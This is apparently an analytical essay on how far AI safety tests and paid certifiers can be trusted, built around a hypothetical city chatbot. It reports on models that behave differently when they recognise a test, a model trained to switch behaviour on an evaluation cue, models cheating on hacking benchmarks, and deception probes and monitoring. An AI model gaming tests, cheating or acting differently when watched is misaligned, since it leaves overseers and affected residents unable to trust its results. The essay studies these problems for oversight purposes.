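*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the problem mathematically. A "hypothesis" *θ* describes how a system would act in every possible conversation, including those nobody tests. It gives the probability π*_θ*(*a* | *h*, *z*) of each answer *a*, where *h* is the conversation so far and *z* is any signal correlated with being in a test, which could be as simple as a turn of phrase that recurs in the test questions.

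The theorem has three assumptions:

- the evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of conversations;
- the possible hypotheses include some on which the system's answers depend on *z*;
- at least two different hypotheses, *θ* and *θ′*, give identical behaviour throughout the tested set and different behaviour outside it.

Under these assumptions, no test confined to that set can tell *θ* from *θ′* by behaviour alone.

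The proof follows the probability of a transcript. Each transcript arises from the evaluator's questions and the system's answers in turn. To get its probability, multiply the probability of each question by the probability of each answer, then average over the signals that can occur in the test:

P*_θ*(transcript) = Σ*_z* P(*z* | test) × Π*ᵢ* [P(questionᵢ) × π*_θ*(answerᵢ | conversation so far, *z*)].

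The evaluator chooses the questions, so their probabilities are the same under *θ* and *θ′*. The answers have the same probabilities by the third assumption. Every factor is therefore the same under both, so every transcript is equally likely, and any rule for passing or failing systems will pass both equally often.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the third assumption, that two such systems are possible. The proof would hold even if neither system could recognise a test, but evaluation awareness makes the assumption easier to believe. Without it, a chatbot with a hidden fault passes only if the test happens to miss the fault, whereas a chatbot that recognises tests can pass however many subjects the test covers.

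Santos-Grueiro gives a toy example in which an agent must cross a grid without stepping in lava. In the test, visible guardrails always surround a bridge. In use, they are present only half the time. One simulated agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed in 0.009% of runs and the other in 0.008%. In use, the careful agent failed in 0.024% of runs and the other in 48.4%. Santos-Grueiro designed the second agent to behave this way, so the results show that a large gap between test and use is possible, but not how common such gaps are.

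The paper's experiment with a real language model is less convincing. Santos-Grueiro trained a small model to give one label when told it was being evaluated and another when told it was in ordinary use, and it did so perfectly on new questions. When he reworded these instructions, it gave the intended label only 15.9% of the time. He interprets the difference as a gap of about 0.84 between policies. But in the 1,440 cases where the reworded instructions still meant "evaluation", the model never gave the label for ordinary use. It gave the right label 458 times and no valid label in the other 982. The experiment shows that developers can train a model to switch its behaviour on a cue, but this particular switch was fragile.

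The theorem doesn't show that any existing system misbehaves outside tests, or that tests are uninformative. A single violation still rules out the hypothesis that a system never commits one. The theorem also doesn't make the two hypotheses equally likely. The city may have good reasons outside the theorem, such as how the vendor trained the model, to think that the model has no tendency to change its conduct under test. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional and "not intended as a universal impossibility result".

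A second result in the paper suggests what evaluators can do. Let *V* be the largest possible difference, between test and use, in the probability of any kind of answer. Let *I* be the information, measured in natural units, that everything the system can observe carries about which setting it is in. Then

*V* ≤ √(2*I*).

If the system can't tell the settings apart at all, *I* is zero and its conduct can't differ between them. Suppose half of all conversations are tests, and the system can guess correctly which setting it is in at most 60% of the time. Then *I* is about 0.02, and its violation rate in use can exceed its test rate by at most about 20 percentage points. If it can guess correctly at most 51% of the time, the limit is about two points.

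So the city gains a lot by making its test look like real use, for example by building test conversations from residents' enquiries, with their consent. But even two extra percentage points would double a 2% breach rate and make a claim that breaches are one in a million meaningless.

### Which claims test results can carry

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile* if an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may well be true, but they object that people treat it as better supported than it is.

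They sort claims by whether evidence from behaviour is enough or whether evidence from the model's internal workings, which they call mechanistic evidence, is also needed. The examples here come from the city's chatbot.

| Type of claim | Example | Behavioural evidence | Mechanistic evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias or on loss of robustness | It gives worse advice in at most 7% of enquiries in shaky English | Sufficient | Not needed |
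| Presence of a capability | It can explain an appeal in Somali | Sufficient | Not needed |
| Absence of a hidden objective | It isn't trying to reduce the number of appeals | Insufficient | Needed |
| Absence of deception | It never sets out to mislead a resident | Insufficient | Needed |

The row on capabilities is the most secure. One good explanation in Somali shows that the chatbot can give one, whatever information it has about the test. Showing that a system *lacks* a capability is much harder. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without developing harder tasks.

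"Sufficient" is too generous a description of behavioural evidence about bias. Seth and Sankarapu argue that a model which conceals a hidden objective during a test produces the same results as a model without one. Similarly, a chatbot that treats everyone equally only when it recognises a test would show no bias in the results. Concealment is less plausible for bias, which usually comes from patterns in the training data and which a chatbot has no obvious reason to hide, whereas it is part of what people fear about hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu are more careful in their text, where they describe behavioural evidence on such moderate claims as "often adequate".

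They also compared seven laws and governance frameworks with the access that independent assessors can routinely get. None matched that access throughout, but Singapore's AI Verify came closest because many of its claims break down into parts that an outsider can test. It too leaves hidden objectives and deception unresolved. The ratings depend on the two researchers' judgement of what access is routine, but the pattern is a useful warning to anyone writing an ethical requirement. If requirement Z made the vendor show that its chatbot "has no intention to mislead", body X could collect transcripts for years without getting the right kind of evidence.

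### Evidence from inside the model and from use

The natural response is to stop relying on behavioural tests alone. Researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise when the model is being deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu report a study in which these probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They also describe a blind contest to uncover a model's hidden objective, in which teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data. The contest is good evidence that access helps, but it doesn't show how much the tools themselves contributed.

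A 1% false-alarm rate, though low for a laboratory, is high for a large service. If 100 of a million daily conversations were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 innocent ones. Someone would have to read about 100 flagged conversations to find each real case. Researchers also have to train and check a probe on examples they already know to be deceptive, so it may not detect kinds of deception nobody has thought of. The larger obstacle today is that probes need the model's internal data, which independent assessors usually can't get. Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability isn't mature enough to close the gap by itself.

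Monitoring avoids the problem of artificial tests by examining what the system does with real users. A March 2026 NIST report on the challenges of monitoring deployed AI systems describes a growing need for monitoring alongside evaluation before launch. Monitoring works well for common violations. If 0.3% of conversations contained a violation, reviewers who read 1,000 random conversations a day would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one on the first day. But if only one of a service's million daily conversations contained a violation, the reviewers would take an average of 1,000 days to find one.

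Automated scans can cover far more, provided that they search the right records. To find its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and identified three cases. The scan missed a group of transcripts that also involved internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which was discovered only in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, and the search found no further cases as serious as the first four. This is fairly reassuring about the transcripts covered, but the fourth incident shows that a developer can overlook an incident in its own records for months.

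Monitoring also detects harm only after it has begun. The city can often tolerate this delay because it can correct the chatbot, contact the affected residents, and perhaps accept their late appeals. Uuk and colleagues consider monitoring necessary but insufficient for the most severe losses of control, because people might be unable to detect such an incident, trace its cause, or recover from it.

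### A low-risk conclusion built on limited capability

Anthropic's August report shows how a developer argues about conduct that tests can't settle. It makes a chain of claims, much like an assurance case. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that runs through all its behaviour without the company knowing. The company bases this on its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. It also claims that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

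Using several kinds of support is sensible, but they aren't fully independent. Experience with earlier models also comes largely from observing their behaviour, so if models recognise tests more often than the company believes, more than one kind of support weakens at once.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They accepted this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them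 think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers report that they changed none of their conclusions. Because they were reading the developer's best case, their doubts about the evidence carry more weight than their agreement with the report's conclusion.

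METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on another part of Anthropic's February report, which covered the risk that its models would automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that the model wasn't capable enough. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, which included a small staff survey.

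An argument from limited capability doesn't require anyone to know a model's motives, because whether a model would carry out a catastrophic plan matters less if it can't. But this argument doesn't help the city, since even a very weak chatbot can give worse advice to a resident with shaky English. It also becomes weaker as models improve. In June, METR's hardest available tasks failed to set an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities, though METR still judged the model unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

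## Do certifiers have the means and the motive to refuse?

Body X's certificate is useful to the city only if X would have refused to certify an unsound chatbot. If X approves 95% of sound chatbots and 90% of unsound ones, its certificate hardly changes the odds that a chatbot is sound. X may have good tests and still approve nearly every chatbot, because certifiers are usually businesses and the vendors are their customers.

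### What a refusal costs the certifier

The vendor normally chooses the certifier, pays the fee and controls what the assessors can examine. Let *R* be the value of the future business that X would lose by refusing. Let *d* be the chance that someone exposes a wrong certificate, and *L* the loss to X if that happens, from damages, a withdrawn accreditation or a ruined name. On money alone, X gains by approving an unsound chatbot whenever

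*R* > *d* × *L*.

Suppose a vendor's business is worth €100,000 to an assessor over the next few years, and an exposed mistake would cost the assessor €2 million. If the chance of exposure is 2%, the expected loss is €40,000, so the assessor is better off financially approving the system. At 10%, the expected loss rises to €200,000 and exceeds the value of the business. Many assessors would refuse even when approval is more profitable, but they may lose work to others who wouldn't. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that a credible audit market would also protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless rivals.

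The usual reply is that a certifier depends on its reputation, so *L* is very large. This argument works when buyers eventually find out who was wrong, as they do when a bridge collapses. Unequal advice is much harder to notice because each resident sees only one answer, so *d* stays small however large *L* is.

A vendor can also shop around for a lenient certifier. If nine out of ten would refuse its chatbot, it only needs to find the tenth. Unlike retaking a test until the score is high enough, this doesn't depend on luck.

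Weak applicants may also want certification most, because a vendor with a poor record may gain much more from it than one that everyone already trusts. However, *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, suggests that some companies seek certification because of their values or to set their brand apart.

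Of 100 hypothetical vendors, 80 are sound and 20 are unsound. If 30% of the sound vendors and 80% of the unsound ones apply, X receives 24 sound applications and 16 unsound ones. If X then approves all the sound applicants and refuses half of the unsound ones, 8 of the 32 certified vendors are unsound (25%), compared with 12 of the 68 uncertified vendors (about 18%). The city would do better to choose a vendor without the certificate, despite X's screening.

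### New York City's bias audits

The longest-running test of paid outside auditors for AI comes from New York City. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must post the results on its website and notify applicants that it uses such a tool. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the employer or in the outcome, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

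The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio for women is 0.76. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum, so an auditor has no grounds for refusing a tool. The law is therefore a test only of what happens when the audited party controls whether an audit takes place and whether anyone sees it.

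For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

The other 95% had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and an employer can decide for itself that its tool falls outside the law, for example because managers give other factors at least as much weight as the tool's score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't check whether that is true, and Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this uncertainty. Their sample was largely employers that recruit from one university, so the rate may differ for warehouses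 or restaurants.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. Yet some of the people in the audit industry interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) estimated that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would fall below 0.8. Several auditors also said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Selective publication could produce this pattern even if every auditor is honest. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 40 get good results and 60 get bad ones. If 36 of the 40 publish their results but only 3 of the 60 do, 92% of the published audits show good results. Wright and colleagues can't prove that this happened, and they also allow for mismeasurement. They know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but they don't know why.

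An employer has a financial reason not to publish a low ratio. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 a year, whereas the ratio could serve as evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. The city also relied on complaints for enforcement during the study, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints.

The State Comptroller later audited the law's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in the December 2025 audit. The department has committed to most of the audit's recommendations, so the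 2023 figures may no longer describe what employers do (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

The rules also largely left auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Two auditors could both follow the rules and do work of very different quality, and an employer could hire whichever was cheaper or more lenient.

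### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Nobody has run an experiment on the incentives of AI certifiers. The best experiment on paid auditors took place in Gujarat, India, where certain industrial plants had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

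The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In the control group, each plant continued to choose and pay its own auditor. In the other group, the researchers changed several things together. They randomly assigned auditors to plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent institutions did back-checks, repeating a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

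Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but according to the back-checks, 59% did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

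Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported pollution more truthfully under the new rules. This is strong evidence that the false reports came from motive rather than a lack of skill. The trial can't cleanly separate the effects of random assignment, pooled fees and back-checks, because the same auditors worked under all three.

The incentives carry over to AI fairly directly, since an AI certifier also depends on the company it judges, but the measurement carries over less well. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second assessor of the city's chatbot would need the same version, the same definition of worse advice and a validated judge before a different result could count against the first assessor. Two honest assessors could disagree indefinitely about whether a system "respects human dignity", so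 a back-check of that requirement would not expose a dishonest assessor.

The plants' response also depended on the regulator's power to close them. If no one penalises a vendor for a poor audit result, honest auditing may produce accurate reports without leading the vendor to change its chatbot.

### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe's privacy seals were more like an AI ethics mark. Websites applied for them voluntarily, paid TRUSTe for them, and displayed them to visitors who couldn't see what happened to their data.

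In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, first circulated in 2006, Benjamin Edelman compared 874 sites certified by TRUSTe with several hundred thousand others. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically tested each site's downloads for spyware and entered a new email address in each sign-up form to see how much spam arrived. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites as untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the rest. With 874 sites, sampling error gives the first figure a range of about 4% to 7%, so chance can't explain the gap.

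Edelman also examined TRUSTe's handling of complaints. It had received more than 3,000 since January 2003, and by its own published account none had led it to revoke a seal or require a member to change its practices. Unlike TRUSTe's members, those of a rival privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, which reviewed applicants more strictly, were slightly more trustworthy than other sites. This suggests that marks attract bad applicants when they are easy to get, not simply because they exist.

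But the comparison is observational, so the kinds of business that applied may account for part of the difference. A site that collects no personal data, for example, has little use for a privacy seal and little opportunity to send spam. SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe also used different criteria. A site whose privacy policy openly allowed it to sell addresses could follow that policy, earn the seal honestly, and still expose its visitors to spam. In that case, TRUSTe's mistake would be its choice of what to certify.

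In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, announced a settlement with TRUSTe over a plainer failure. The agency charged that TRUSTe had told consumers it rechecked certified sites every year but had skipped the check in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review, which would not have deterred a certifier weighing *d* × *L*.

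### Implants that passed every inspection

Certification can also fail when the certifier does not want to be lenient. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to put the CE mark on its implants and sell them across the EU.

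Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP. It announced all of them in advance and never examined the implants or the company's business records. PIP hid the industrial gel before inspectors arrived. Purchase records might have exposed the fraud by showing that PIP bought far too little medical gel to fill the implants it made. French health inspectors found the industrial gel in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. PIP's founder later went to prison for fraud.

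TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it and that it had done all the rules required. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice partly agreed, ruling that a medical-device certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but must take all the necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may not comply. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

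The PIP case shows how little an assessor may learn from a cooperative client. A single case can't show how often certifiers miss such fraud, and this one doesn't establish that TÜV Rheinland suspected the truth and kept quiet to protect its fee. An AI vendor could deceive X with less effort than PIP, which had to move drums of silicone. The vendor could connect the assessors to a carefully supervised version of the chatbot while residents use another. Assessors with access to the live service's logs could catch this by comparing version numbers.

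### Remedies

Random assignment and pooled fees both reduce *R*, because X can't win another contract from the vendor by pleasing it. The Gujarat trial supports the package that included both measures, and Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015. The difficulty for AI is the supply of assessors. Singapore's accreditation programme began with only five testing firms. Choosing randomly between even two qualified firms would stop a vendor from picking the more lenient one, but including unqualified firms could leave the city worse off.

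Even small back-checks can increase *d*. Suppose X has certified that a chatbot gives worse advice in at most 2% of conversations, and a second body repeats the test on 200 new, independent conversations. If the second body investigates whenever it finds nine or more breaches, it will catch a chatbot with a true rate of 6% about 85% of the time, and wrongly suspect one with a rate of 2% about 2% of the time. Because X doesn't know which certificates will be checked, checking a modest sample of them affects how X treats every client. The second body has to be independent of the vendor too, or it will have the same conflict of interest as X.

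The EU drew a similar lesson from PIP. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires certification bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years. A certifier could do the equivalent for a chatbot by sending test messages through the public website without telling the vendor when. This is cheap and leaves the vendor little chance to prepare a special version. No trial has measured how much surprise visits reduce fraud on their own.

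Among these remedies, accreditation has the weakest support as a cure for bad incentives. An accreditation body can exclude incompetent certifiers, and the threat of losing accreditation adds to *L*. But TÜV Rheinland held an official designation throughout the PIP affair, and accreditation typically doesn't change who pays the assessment firm. Qualifications for individual assessors, which the British government chose, have the same limit.

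The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) estimated that more than 524 companies were selling AI assurance in the UK, with a gross value added of about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of this market. The roadmap prioritised certifying assessors over certifying AI systems. It planned a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics and then work on skills and access to information, as groundwork for a future scheme to certify or register assurance professionals. Registered professionals who could lose the right to practise have a reason to resist a client's pressure, as doctors and accountants do. A voluntary code without a register gives much less protection. The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, has since left office.

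Liability raises *L* directly, but it works slowly. The Paris judgment against TÜV Rheinland came eleven years after inspectors found the gel, and the managers who plan a certifier's visits may have retired by then. Liability can also be too severe. A certifier that faces ruin for one wrong approval but no penalty for a wrong refusal will turn away chatbots that meet the criteria, raise its fees or leave the market, which will hurt small vendors first. X could instead be liable for failing to do the checks it promised, as in the TRUSTe case, without having to guarantee that no resident will ever get bad advice.

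### Auditors for the largest AI companies

The United States is about to start using many paid outside auditors before it has settled most of these questions. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI), which created no new legal requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

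In early December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company can therefore keep its pledge to hire an auditor by signing a contract, whatever the auditor later finds. Because the minimum standards are due a month after the hiring deadline, an auditor may also start work before knowing what to audit against.

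The accord doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap and gives the example of a firm that assesses controls it helped to design. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter entry rules, but the gap is plain in the text. Desai's proposed remedies include disclosing commercial relationships before the work begins, publishing the scope and limits of each assessment, and subjecting assessors to independent quality review. Disclosure would help readers discount a report that favours the client, but unlike the Gujarat reforms, it would leave the auditor just as dependent on that client.

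Anthropic had already chosen an evaluator in September. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that staff from the consulting firm Accenture will work inside Anthropic to attack its newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test the safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. For Accenture, *R* could therefore include far more than an audit fee. But Accenture also has a worldwide reputation to lose, and evaluators who work inside a company for years may see things that a visitor would miss.

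Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government sources, and that it was paying directly because neither existed yet. There were also no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. A pooled fund would be easier to create by 31 December than those standards, since six companies with the same deadline could pay into one account and let someone else assign the auditors.

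## What happens when a test result is used as a certificate

A test result can do harm when someone treats it as a general assurance, even if the result is accurate and the certifier honest. Koyejo warns against this by distinguishing a compass from a certificate. Some people think the danger is exaggerated because buyers know that scores are rough. Whether this is so depends on how people use a published result. They may apply it beyond what was tested, train systems to score well on the test, trust the result too much, or cite it in place of their own judgement. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

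### A narrow finding gets a broad name

HireVue sells software for interviewing and assessing job applicants. In 2020 it hired ORCAA, an auditing firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. The auditors examined one use of the software, the ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. In January 2021 HireVue issued a press release that presented the company as a leader in the ethical use of AI in hiring and reported the auditors' conclusion that the assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, objected that the publicity made a narrow review look like a general clearance. An employer recruiting experienced nurses could easily have assumed that the auditors had examined the assessment it was about to buy.

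The hiring company pymetrics had applicants play short computer games and compared their results with those of an employer's successful staff. It paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to inspect its code and data. They asked whether the software enforced the four-fifths rule (the rule of thumb that New York's auditors use) before a model went into service, and whether a mistake or a dishonest employee could get round the check. They found that it did enforce the rule, but they didn't ask whether the games identify people who will do the job well. A lottery would also satisfy the rule, because it selects from every group at about the same rate.

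The auditors and pymetrics employees jointly described the audit in a 2021 paper, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. "Fair" is too strong a word for what they had checked, but the paper sets out the audit's questions, so a careful reader can see what it left out. Readers of HireVue's press release were less able to see what that company's audit had left out. Neither case shows that anyone hired or rejected the wrong person because of the publicity. But both companies had a real audit with a favourable result, and the cases show how small a change can make such a result sound broader than it was.

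The city could do the same by accident. Its team finds that version Y gives worse advice in at most 7% of written English enquiries about housing support. A manager tells the council that the chatbot "passed its fairness test", and the website then calls it "independently tested and fair". Nobody has lied, but the website leaves out the version, the language, the benefit, the 7% figure and the definition of worse advice.

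Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, describe benchmarks as turning "a limited technical performance into public evidence" of qualities such as safety. They themselves overstate the role of benchmarks in the EU's AI Act, writing that it requires benchmarking of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems, and that this determines whether a model can go on the market. The Act does require those three qualities, but its article on them only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, and no benchmark score decides whether a vendor may sell a system.

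### The score becomes a target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose half of the residents' enquiries are of a kind that the city's test covers, and the chatbot gives unequal advice in 4% of these and 4% of the rest. While nobody acts on the score, it is a good guide to the whole service, because the same faults cause unequal advice in both groups. The council then announces that it will launch only a chatbot that scores 2% or less. The vendor writes special instructions for the tested enquiries, which cut their rate of unequal advice to 1%. The instructions also make the chatbot less careful elsewhere, and the rate for the other enquiries rises to 5%. The score has improved by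 three-quarters, but the overall rate has fallen only from 4% to 3%. The tested enquiries are no longer a good guide to the rest, even though the test items are the same as before and the judge has made no mistakes.

Developers have strong reasons to work on scores in this way. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as admitting that the published results for the Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. They also report that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI and the benchmark's maker, Epoch AI, kept the arrangement secret until the release, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI kept to the agreement, though nothing in this account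 shows that it didn't.

Models can also cheat on tests themselves. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 records. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed an average of 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated by, for example, searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's files. Using the pass rate to measure hacking skill would therefore have overestimated it by more than half on average, and as much as fivefold for some models.

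Under the strictest instructions not to cheat, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. With only 23 tasks per model and one run of each, some of those increases may be chance.

Similar doubts apply to tests of whether a model has good aims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies report results on various alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Cotra also worries that people are discussing how to audit companies' safety claims before those claims are precise enough to audit.

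### Safety scores that follow ability

A score can also improve because the model has become more capable, even if no one cheated or worked on the test. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for safety benchmarks whose scores improve in this way. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety.

They first took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and put all the tests on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This one combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation. In symbols, if *B* is the table of standardised results and *PC*₁ is the list of weights, the ability score of model *i* is

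Ability*ᵢ* = (*B* · *PC*₁)*ᵢ*.

Finally, they ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

The correlation was 0.787 for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations marked by an AI judge, and 0.621 for Chatbot Arena, where the public votes for the better of two anonymous answers. The correlations with the amount of computation used in training were almost the same, at 0.798 and 0.615. For comparison, the ability tests correlated with each other at 0.675 on average, and two American college-entrance exams in mathematics correlate at 0.815. MT-Bench therefore behaved like another test of ability. With only 26 models, its true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.55 to 0.90, so the exact ranking of the two benchmarks means little.

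These two benchmarks were easy to criticize. People prefer answers from more capable models, so a test of people's preferences was always likely to follow ability. Few buyers would now accept such a test as evidence of safety, although researchers described these tests as measures of "alignment". Desai and colleagues' later results were more mixed, since accuracy on BBQ followed reasoning ability but over-refusal scores largely didn't.

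A safety score that correlates highly with ability can still be useful, since a model that reads better may really give residents better advice. But when the score is a condition for release, the developer can meet it by training a larger model, which it was going to do anyway, and announce the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark be published with its correlation with ability. This would be an improvement and take little effort. As they warn, though, a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, because even a random number would have a correlation near zero.

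### Who trusts the label

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others about using AI with and without a certification label. The label increased trust and willingness to use the system. The effect was larger when the stakes were high, which is where an undeserved label would do the most harm. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy and data protection more readily than worries about how well the system performs.

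People ought to trust a system more after a competent outsider has checked it, so higher trust isn't necessarily excessive. To show that people over-trust labels, researchers would have to vary the strength of the evidence behind the label and find that trust stayed the same. The survey also measured what people said they would do, and many residents who need housing support will use the city's chatbot whether they trust it or not. The study is good evidence that a label influences people, but it doesn't show whether they can tell a strong label from a weak one.

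Professionals seem less likely to take benchmark scores at face value. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks at work or decided against it, and Koyejo cites these interviews as evidence that product and policy staff have doubts about benchmarks. The interviewees complained that benchmarks had poorly defined goals and didn't reflect real use, and some said the same about tests their own organisations had built. But people who have thought hard enough about benchmarks to reject them are the least likely to be misled by scores, and a small town's procurement officer may have no such experience.

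In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues warn policymakers against placing "disproportionate trust" in benchmarks. The warning carries some weight because the researchers work at the European Commission's own research centre. They reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024, more than half from 2023 or later. But they deliberately collected work that criticises benchmarks, so the review can show what kinds of faults exist, but not how common they are or how many officials overlook them.

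### When the number takes the blame

Suppose the chatbot gives a resident the wrong appeal deadline and the resident loses their home. The council says the chatbot scored 98% on a recognised benchmark, the vendor says it submitted the benchmark score the council asked for, and the benchmark's builders say they made it for comparing research models. All three statements may be true, and nobody has accepted responsibility for using the chatbot. Under the testing profession's *Standards*, the council had to justify this new use of the score, but a council that thinks of the score as a certificate won't realise this.

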